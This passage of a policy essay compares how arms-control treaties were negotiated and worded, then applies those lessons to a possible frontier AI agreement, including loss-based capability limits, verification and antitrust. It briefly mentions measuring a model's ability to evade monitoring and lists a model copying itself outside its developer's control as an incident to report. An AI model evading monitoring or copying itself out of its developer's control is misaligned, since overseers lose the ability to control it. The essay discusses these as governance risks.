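Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thinks the obvious choice is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Investigations of alleged use would fit there, and negotiators would not have to balance them against promises of technical cooperation. But the Protocol does not ban developing or stockpiling the weapons, so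 the move would leave the main gap open.

The convention may still have done a lot of good. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. But most governments may have had little use for such weapons anyway, and without inspections it is hard to tell how much of their restraint is due to the ban.

### Troop exercises from Helsinki to Stockholm

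In the 1970s, governments on both sides of the Cold War worried that a large military exercise could disguise a surprise attack. The *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975 therefore included measures to make exercises more predictable. Eleven years later, the same 35 states revised them in Stockholm. The US Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) contains the new text and its history.

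| Subject | Helsinki, 1975 | Score | Stockholm, 1986 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large exercises | Notify others 21 days ahead if more than 25,000 troops take part | 4 | Notify others 42 days ahead if at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks take part | 5 |
| Observers | Invite them "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis" | 1 | Invite every other state to exercises of at least 17,000 troops | 5 |
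| Troop movements | States "may, at their own discretion" notify others | 1 | Notify others of large transfers into or within the zone, as for exercises | 5 |
| Very large exercises | No limit | 0 | None above 75,000 troops unless announced about two years ahead | 5 |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the border with another European state | – | Everything west of the Urals | – |
| Inspection | None | – | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal | – |

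The Helsinki rule on large exercises was already precise, although it rested on a "voluntary basis". According to a declassified US State Department cable, both Washington and Moscow preferred voluntary measures, but some appeared less voluntary than others because the text used "will" instead of "may". The provisions on observers and troop movements were loose.

States' behaviour partly followed this difference. In an article for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, the retired German colonel Wolfgang Richter counts 72 large exercises that states notified between 1975 and 1986. Observers attended 47 of them. The text only encouraged states to notify smaller exercises. They notified 53, and observers attended 19.

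Western governments did more than the text asked. By February 1976, Britain and its allies had announced eight exercises, although only three exceeded the text's threshold of 25,000 troops, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1976), Britain's parliamentary record. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact did less to invite observers. In July 1984, another minister told Parliament that the Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major exercise in 1979 (Hansard (1984)).

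Linos and Pegram found a similar pattern with the Paris Principles, where reluctant governments met the firm provisions and neglected the flexible ones. But Richter's figures don't show how many large exercises went unannounced. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, written as the Stockholm talks ended, called compliance with the voluntary measures "spotty to non-existent".

The Stockholm Document replaced reliance on goodwill with an inspection procedure. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air. Disagreement over whether the suspicion was reasonable could not delay the inspection. Like the Helsinki text, the document was politically rather than legally binding.

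The text still had weak points. A state could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. If it held an exercise without warning its own troops, it had to notify other states only when the exercise began and invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. In the 2010s Russia used this exception repeatedly for large snap exercises.

### Why the Soviet Union accepted inspection

The tightening began with the mandate for the talks. France proposed a conference on European disarmament in 1978, and the Helsinki states spent three years in Madrid negotiating its terms. In 1983 they agreed that new measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to all of Europe. Kosaka, in *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a history based on British, French and American archives, explains that the Soviet Union wanted vaguer terms but also wanted the conference,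 which it hoped would hamper NATO's deployment of new missiles. The mandate was far more specific than the one on autonomous weapons that states accepted in Geneva in November 2026.

The Soviet side nevertheless spent much of the first eighteen months in Stockholm proposing declarations, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, while NATO wanted measures it could check. Western governments offered to discuss a promise not to use force in exchange for concrete rules on exercises. This was a small concession because the UN Charter already contained such a promise. Lundin, a Swedish diplomat at the time, recalls in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019) that the agenda the delegations settled on in October 1985 left out the declaratory nuclear proposals.

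Inspection remained the main obstacle until the summer of 1986. Britain and West Germany, worried that the talks would fail, drafted a compromise on the assumption that the Soviet Union would not accept inspections. The German version would have relied on stronger rules for observers instead. Then Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in March 1985, invited the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to a Politburo meeting on 26 June and sided with him against Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff. Two months later Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* called this the real breakthrough.

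Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the decision to Gorbachev, Grinevsky and the new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl disaster that April was decisive. Lundin remembers strong military resistance to the idea in several countries, not only the Soviet Union.

After that, the negotiators mostly bargained over numbers. NATO had wanted notification to start at 6,000 troops and the Soviet side at 20,000, and they settled on the midpoint, 13,000. It was harder to agree on who would provide the aircraft for inspections, because each side feared spying or obstruction. West Germany solved this with what Kosaka calls "intentionally vague wording", under which the two states would choose the aircraft by "mutual agreement". A text can evidently be exact about the main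 duty and ambiguous about a detail that would otherwise prevent agreement. The negotiators also stopped the clock, as their successors would in Geneva, and adopted a document dated 19 September on 22 September.

Consensus allowed a precise result, but only after the Soviet Union changed its mind. The Helsinki text helped keep a forum open in the meantime. When Soviet delegates walked out of the other arms talks in late 1983, only the Stockholm conference survived. Its successor tightened the rules further. NATO failed to get a yearly exchange of data on military forces in 1986 but obtained one in the Vienna Document of 1990 (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists).

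The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have also met regularly for decades but have achieved much less, partly because military exercises are easier to check than laboratories. Satellites can see 300 tanks, and an inspector can count them without learning many secrets. The reasons were also political. In 1986 the Soviet Union, the main opponent of inspection, gave way, but in 2001 the United States, which had insisted on inspecting Soviet exercises, refused a scheme that would have opened its own laboratories.

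### Landmines and cluster munitions outside the consensus forum

Governments that wanted to ban landmines went ahead without the opponents. In May 1996, the parties to the conventional weapons convention, the forum that now handles autonomous weapons, revised their rules on mines by consensus, but the result disappointed supporters of a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning landmines.

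| | Protocol of May 1996 | Ottawa treaty of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rule | Consensus | Two-thirds vote available |
| Mines covered | Those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | The same definition without "primarily" |
| Use | Allowed if metal detectors can find the mines and they either self-destruct or lie in a fenced, marked area | Banned |
| Stockpiles and production | Mostly allowed | Banned, with four years to destroy stockpiles |
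| Main figures | Of self-destructing mines, 90% must do so within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days | Clear all mined areas within ten years, with extensions possible |
| Delay | Up to nine years for the main technical standards | None |
| Parties | Just over 100, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan | About 160, none of those five |

The 1996 protocol was weak, but most of it wasn't vague. Its standard for self-destructing mines scores four points, and the Ottawa treaty's duty to destroy stockpiles scores five because that treaty's parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission. The consensus text weakened the rules by setting standards that some armies could already meet and giving the others years to catch up. The exception was the word "primarily" in the definition of an anti-personnel mine, which let a government argue that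 a mine with a second purpose fell outside the definition.

Moving the landmine negotiations out of the consensus forum changed what the text demanded much more than how precise it was. It also changed how the sponsors treated a reluctant power. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for some of its anti-tank systems, and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. By contrast, sponsors of the AI texts have usually softened their drafts to attract more signatures, even when no rule required it.

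Requests for exceptions may have been easier to refuse because the treaty covered mines. A country that clears its fields benefits whether or not the United States joins, so the treaty was worth having without every major power. The campaigners had also settled on a total ban, which made each requested exception stand out.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same route. In 2006 the parties to the conventional weapons convention would not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. About 110 states are parties to it, but the United States, Russia and China are not.

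The Convention on Cluster Munitions precisely defines the weapons it bans. A weapon is exempt only if it has fewer than ten bomblets, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. The treaty also lets its members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions. NATO members needed that clause to keep operating with American forces, so the United States influenced the text without attending the negotiations.

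In 2011 the older forum tried to catch up with a protocol, supported by the major military powers, that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments, many of them parties to the stricter treaty, refused because a second, weaker text might make the newer weapons look acceptable. As in Antalya fifteen years later, the states that wanted a stronger agreement used the consensus rule to block a weak one.

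### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus and adopted it that September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

However, the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it. The majority overcame the veto on adoption but kept this clause, which lets any of the 44 block entry into force. India objected to being on the list and has never signed, and neither have Pakistan and North Korea. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after the vote, the treaty is still not in force.

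After a veto blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its sponsors took the text to the UN General Assembly. The treaty required only 50 ratifications from any countries, so no particular country could hold up its entry into force. It took effect in December 2014. The United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, Russia never signed, and China joined in 2020.

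Neither vote made the wording more precise, because both majorities adopted texts that negotiators had written for consensus. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a government must refuse an arms export if there is an "overriding" risk of serious harm, and each government judges for itself what counts as overriding. Reopening the text in New York would have delayed the treaty and might have lost votes. A majority that wants firmer wording therefore has to leave the consensus process before the drafting is finished, as Canada and Norway did. For autonomous weapons, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that 65 parties to the convention could call a negotiating conference open to all states.

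### Whether the treaties changed the conduct of states outside them

Supporters of the Ottawa treaty argue that it made landmines disreputable even for governments that never joined. About 40 of the more than 50 countries that once produced anti-personnel mines have stopped, and legal trade in them has almost disappeared. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and in most years of the 2010s only a few governments, such as Myanmar's and Syria's, laid new ones. In the treaty's first 25 years, the United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002.

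The test-ban treaty seems to have had a similar effect without entering into force. From its adoption to the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. The international monitoring network that the treaty's signatories built in advance detected the North Korean explosions.

Some of this restraint began before the treaties, though. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines and testing nuclear weapons in 1992. It had precision weapons and powerful computers for simulating explosions, so it could do without mines and nuclear tests more easily than most countries. The treaties may have helped keep these policies in place.

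Restraint has been weakest when governments thought they needed the weapon. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border in 2001 and 2002. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the Ottawa treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and some of Ukraine's came from American stocks.

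Members have begun to leave as well. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the Ottawa treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it, and some plan to manufacture mines again. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension.

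The withdrawals suggest that a ban joined only by willing states can reduce a weapon's production and use overall but gives members little protection from a neighbour that never joined. They also show that the ban constrained its members, since governments took on the domestic and diplomatic trouble of leaving to regain a weapon. If the treaty had required only "appropriate restraint" with mines, the five states could have laid them and remained members.

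## Decision rules and wording for a frontier AI agreement

An agreement on frontier AI needs fewer signatures than most treaties, because a rule that the United States and China both enforced would cover almost the whole industry. But an agreement would be nearly worthless if either country stayed out.

Frontier AI is also unusual in how quickly it changes. The Council of Europe's convention opened for signature in September 2024 and cannot take effect before April 2027, by which time the models its drafters knew will be long out of date. A frontier AI agreement therefore needs the consent of two reluctant governments and a way to be updated without obtaining that consent from scratch each time. Most of the design choices below make one of these easier to achieve and the other harder.

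### Who starts, and when the treaty takes effect

Rival powers have written precise rules in a small group before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met privately in London and listed the nuclear goods they would export only under safeguards. The list was exact because customs officers had to know which goods to stop. The group, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, works by consensus and now has 48 members.

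A founding group of the United States and China would have the same advantage, since no third state could block a sentence. But it would have no fallback if the two disagreed. Other countries might also refuse rules they had no part in writing, which matters if a developer can move to one of them.

The governments that most want strict rules hold little of the industry. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. These signatories correspond to the states in the five-state example that would accept an 8 or a 9. They could agree on a strict rule quickly, but it would reach few developers unless they also applied it to models sold in their markets, as the EU does.

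Drafters must next decide what brings the treaty into force. If certain named powers must ratify first, members don't have to restrain themselves while one of those rivals goes ahead. But the test-ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years because some of the states it names have not ratified. A threshold based on shares can also make a particular state's ratification necessary, though less obviously. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications that covered 55% of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States had refused, the total could not reach 55% without Russia, which ratified after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

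Making an AI treaty take effect only when its members hold a set share of computing power would work badly. Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's frontier computing power, China 20% and everyone else 10%. A 55% trigger would let the United States alone decide whether the treaty took effect, and an 85% trigger would give both the United States and China a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Hungary was the 65th state to ratify, in October 1996, which set the start date at 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. The US Senate approved the treaty five days before that date. If it had waited, the United States would have had no seat on the executive council, and American chemical companies would eventually have faced trade restrictions. Requiring a number of ratifications without naming particular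 states can therefore set a deadline for a pivotal state instead of giving it a veto.

The drawback is that early members bear the burdens alone until the others join. An AI treaty could take effect in two stages. Duties to share information and report incidents would begin after a fixed number of ratifications, and limits on developers would begin only once the United States and China had both joined. The first stage could begin even if the second never did.

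### Changing a threshold without a new treaty

Drafters can put general duties in the body of a treaty and the numbers in a technical annex that is easier to amend. The most important choice is which number applies if the parties fail to agree.

| Way of changing a number in the annex | If the parties cannot agree | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The old number stays | Any party |
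| Two-thirds vote | The old number stays | Just over a third of the parties |
| Two-thirds vote that must include the United States and China | The old number stays | Either of them, or just over a third |
| Silence counts as consent | The new number applies | Enough objectors to pass a set share |
| An independent body decides unless the parties overrule it | The new number applies | A large majority acting together |

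The two-thirds vote resembles the ozone adjustment procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the annexes takes effect if the executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party does object, the parties can settle the matter by a two-thirds vote. Even so, after the March 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the parties took twenty months to add that family of chemicals to the list. Shipping rules rely more heavily on treating silence as consent. Amendments to the main treaty on pollution from ships apply automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

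A pivotal state will probably insist on the rule in the third row of the table, which preserves its veto. That rule would still be a large improvement on consensus among 190 governments, because it removes the vetoes of states without frontier developers.

An independent body could act fastest and could hire people who understand the tests, but governments have resisted this kind of arrangement before. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy whose punishments no state could veto. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, rejected the plan.

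A body can also fail after governments have accepted it if appointing its members requires consensus. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization has adopted rulings on trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. This "reverse consensus" stopped losing governments from blocking rulings. But appointing judges to the appeals body still required ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear cases. An AI treaty that gave experts the power to set thresholds would need a default that keeps seats filled when governments can't agree on appointments, such as letting each expert stay until a successor takes over.

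A review date helps only if the agreement sets out what happens to a limit when the parties can't agree on a new one. If the limit lapses unless they renew it, a government that dislikes it can wait for it to expire. If the limit stays until they replace it, that government has a reason to negotiate, but an outdated limit may last for years. For AI, yearly reviews that keep the existing limit by default seem safer, because a wrong limit can be corrected sooner and no government gains by walking out of the talks.

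### One duty in vague and firm form

A vague duty to test models might read: "Parties should take appropriate measures, in line with national circumstances, to promote adequate testing of highly capable models." This wording scores one on the five-question test, because it identifies who must act.

A firm version, which scores five, might read: "From 1 January 2028, each party shall bar developers in its territory from deploying any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, inside the company or outside it, until the treaty's inspectorate has completed the tests in Annex A."

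| Question | Vague version | Firm version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The parties | Each party |
| What must they do? | Unclear ("appropriate measures") | Bar deployment until the tests are complete |
| At what threshold? | Unclear ("highly capable") | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| By when? | No date | From 1 January 2028 |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The inspectorate |
| Score | 1 | 5 |

However, the firm version has a serious flaw because it requires a developer to complete the tests but not to pass them. A company could release a model that failed every test. Adding "and the model has passed" would not be enough to fix this, because someone would have to decide what counts as a pass, and there is no agreed answer for the worst risks.

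This suggests using firm wording for a few acts that governments can already define, such as telling the inspectorate about a large training run, reporting a serious incident within a set number of hours, and giving evaluators access before deployment. The wording could be looser on how each country regulates its companies or weighs benefits against risks. If governments respond as they did to the Paris Principles, drafters should expect little from the loose parts, so any essential commitment has to be firm.

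### A precise limit that measures the wrong thing

OpenAI tried twice in November 2026 to supply the missing number. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a broader argument for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

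*People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary with the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that passing each threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Each principle scores at most one point, for identifying the companies that would have to act, because "evolving" and "sufficient" leave everything else open. Downes called the article a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, because "evolving limits" could be expressed as a figure using perplexity.

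Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and at one quarter the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss. A lower loss means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a private sample of OpenAI's own code, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76.

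Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. With the numbers filled in, that promise would score three points, for naming the actor, the act and the threshold. It sets a milestone instead of a date and names no outside checker.

The measure has advantages over the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, which loosens a limit on operations over time but not a limit on loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Mowshowitz agreed that it was useful, but noted that it covers only the first stage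 of training and that scores from different companies are hard to compare. He also complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative.

Anthropic replied four days later, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test. A cap on the first stage of training would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

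The four OpenAI models below illustrate the first drawback. The capability scores are from Anthropic's index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose companies had agreed that no model's loss could fall below 0.89. The rule would have been precise and easy to apply, but it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. From OpenAI's graph, Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might also have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

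A loss limit might still slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on a standard capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) would have continued under a fixed limit. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to closed models, especially once a limit makes later training the only way to improve. Companies would then spend more on later training, and the limit would probably cut progress by less than half.

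Gaming is harder to quantify. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it assigns zero probability to some correct answers. A real developer would find a less obvious way to game the measure.

The American–Soviet arms control agreement of 1972 is an older example of the same failure. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides kept to the launcher limit and fitted more warheads to their missiles.

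Kaplan would combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. The post also mentions the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. A combination is harder to game, but it can make the rule vague again, because a company near one limit could argue that the other measures matter more. The rule would stay firm if the duty applied as soon as any one measure reached its limit, though it would then stop some harmless models too. Neither company is a neutral judge of the other's preferred measure, but the argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on who makes it, and OpenAI's own figures support it.

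### Singapore, Britain, and the two pivotal states

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider every option for governing AI, including a UN framework convention on safeguards. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also wanted an international institution for technical standards, like the agencies for telecommunications and atomic energy. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. In a discussion the day before, he cited the UN agreements on the sea and the climate, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

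The climate convention is a discouraging model because nearly every government joined at the start and the parties never agreed on a voting rule. Singapore's idea would be much more promising if the first text settled how a majority could change the annexes, as the ozone convention did. This is the most important clause to secure at the start, because a government with a veto will rarely give it up later. A universal convention has an advantage for countries without frontier developers, which the minister said must have a meaningful stake, but they would be bargaining over conduct that only a few governments control.

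Britain is trying a smaller forum, the G20. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" with provisions for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, which Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) regards as necessary. It also includes Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, and works by consensus. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

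A firm G20 communiqué needs US agreement, but a coalition of the willing can publish a firm text without it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law. This gives reluctant G20 members some influence over when British developers face binding rules at home. California passed its law without waiting for an international agreement, and that law is now one of the firmest texts on frontier AI.

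The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed on very little, but some of it is fairly clear. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create what Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The promise to hold the next exchange scores three, for who, what and when. The channel scores two, because the governments have not published what counts as an incident, when the channel will open or who will check that they use it.

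*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese announcements, which differ even though they are short. The United States promised a "Super Intelligence" dialogue "by November 2026", and China promised an "AI" dialogue "in November 2026". President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two terms probably mean the same thing for now. Most researchers, however, use the word for systems far beyond human ability. A later administration that wanted to report fewer incidents could adopt that narrower meaning without changing the text.

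The US-China AI talks had not yet begun by 17 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had announced who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

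### What inspectors could check

The physical side of AI is the easiest to verify. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips and a large power supply, so a government cannot easily hide the data centre. It is much harder to know what the chips are doing, and a copied model is easy to hide because it fits on a few disks.

Most published treaty proposals start from the chips for this reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and check compliance by tracking chips and monitoring how their owners use them. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not exist and that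 new training methods could make the limits less effective.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a milder approach. Developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would adapt better than a fixed ban because it relies on an independent body. But governments would have to give that power to institutes that have so far only tested models and published research, and any decision to pause would depend on what counts as "unacceptable".

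In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use these layers to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools still need development and rigorous testing.

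Secrecy is the other obstacle. The United States rejected inspections of its biological laboratories in 2001 partly to protect commercial secrets, and a frontier model's weights are worth far more than most such secrets. Critics of perplexity tend to overlook that inspectors could measure it without taking the weights. They could bring a sealed text, run the model on it in the company's building and leave with a single number. They would still have to verify that the company had shown them the right model, and the text would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

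Whether a rule can be checked also affects whether negotiators choose it. The 1972 agreement limited launchers because satellites could detect them. An AI treaty is likely to limit chips, operations or loss for much the same reason, although governments fear the model's capabilities.

### Agreements between companies and the law on cartels

Companies could act sooner than governments. OpenAI's November article described how it unilaterally paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would remove much of that disadvantage, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

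The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for slowing development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

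Legal risk gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording that is separate from the need for consensus. Four competitors that firmly promise to stop at the same numerical limit look more like a cartel than four that state a shared belief in "responsible" development. In Kaplan's description, companies would adopt the common limits *individually*, which may be relevant, but parallel promises can still attract a lawsuit.

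A government can solve this by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not colluding. The United States could start from the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Neither an American law nor a waiver would cover Chinese developers, so the fear of falling behind them would remain.

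### Being firm too early

The perplexity dispute is the best argument for leaving some things vague. If governments had written a loss limit into a treaty in 2023, it would have missed reasoning models, and any state with a veto that had benefited from the mistake could have blocked a correction. "Appropriate limits" would at least have avoided that problem. A firm number might also have kept the United States out. Its government opposed even a three-day UN meeting on military AI because of what the meeting might lead to.

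The argument that the science isn't ready for precise wording is strong for capability limits but weak for most other duties. An agreement can specify how soon a developer must report the theft of its model without a theory of intelligence. Where the science isn't ready, naming the missing number, who must propose it and by what date is better than writing "appropriate". The ministers in Seoul did roughly this with their thresholds for severe risk, but there were no consequences when the date passed without proposals. A stronger version would let an expert body's number apply provisionally if governments missed the deadline.

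The American and Chinese governments would probably refuse such a default today. They could more easily finish what they have already promised each other by listing the kinds of incident that call for a warning (such as the theft of a model, or a model copying itself outside its developer's control), naming an office on each side, and setting a 24-hour limit. These steps would raise the channel from two points to four without requiring either government to restrain any company.
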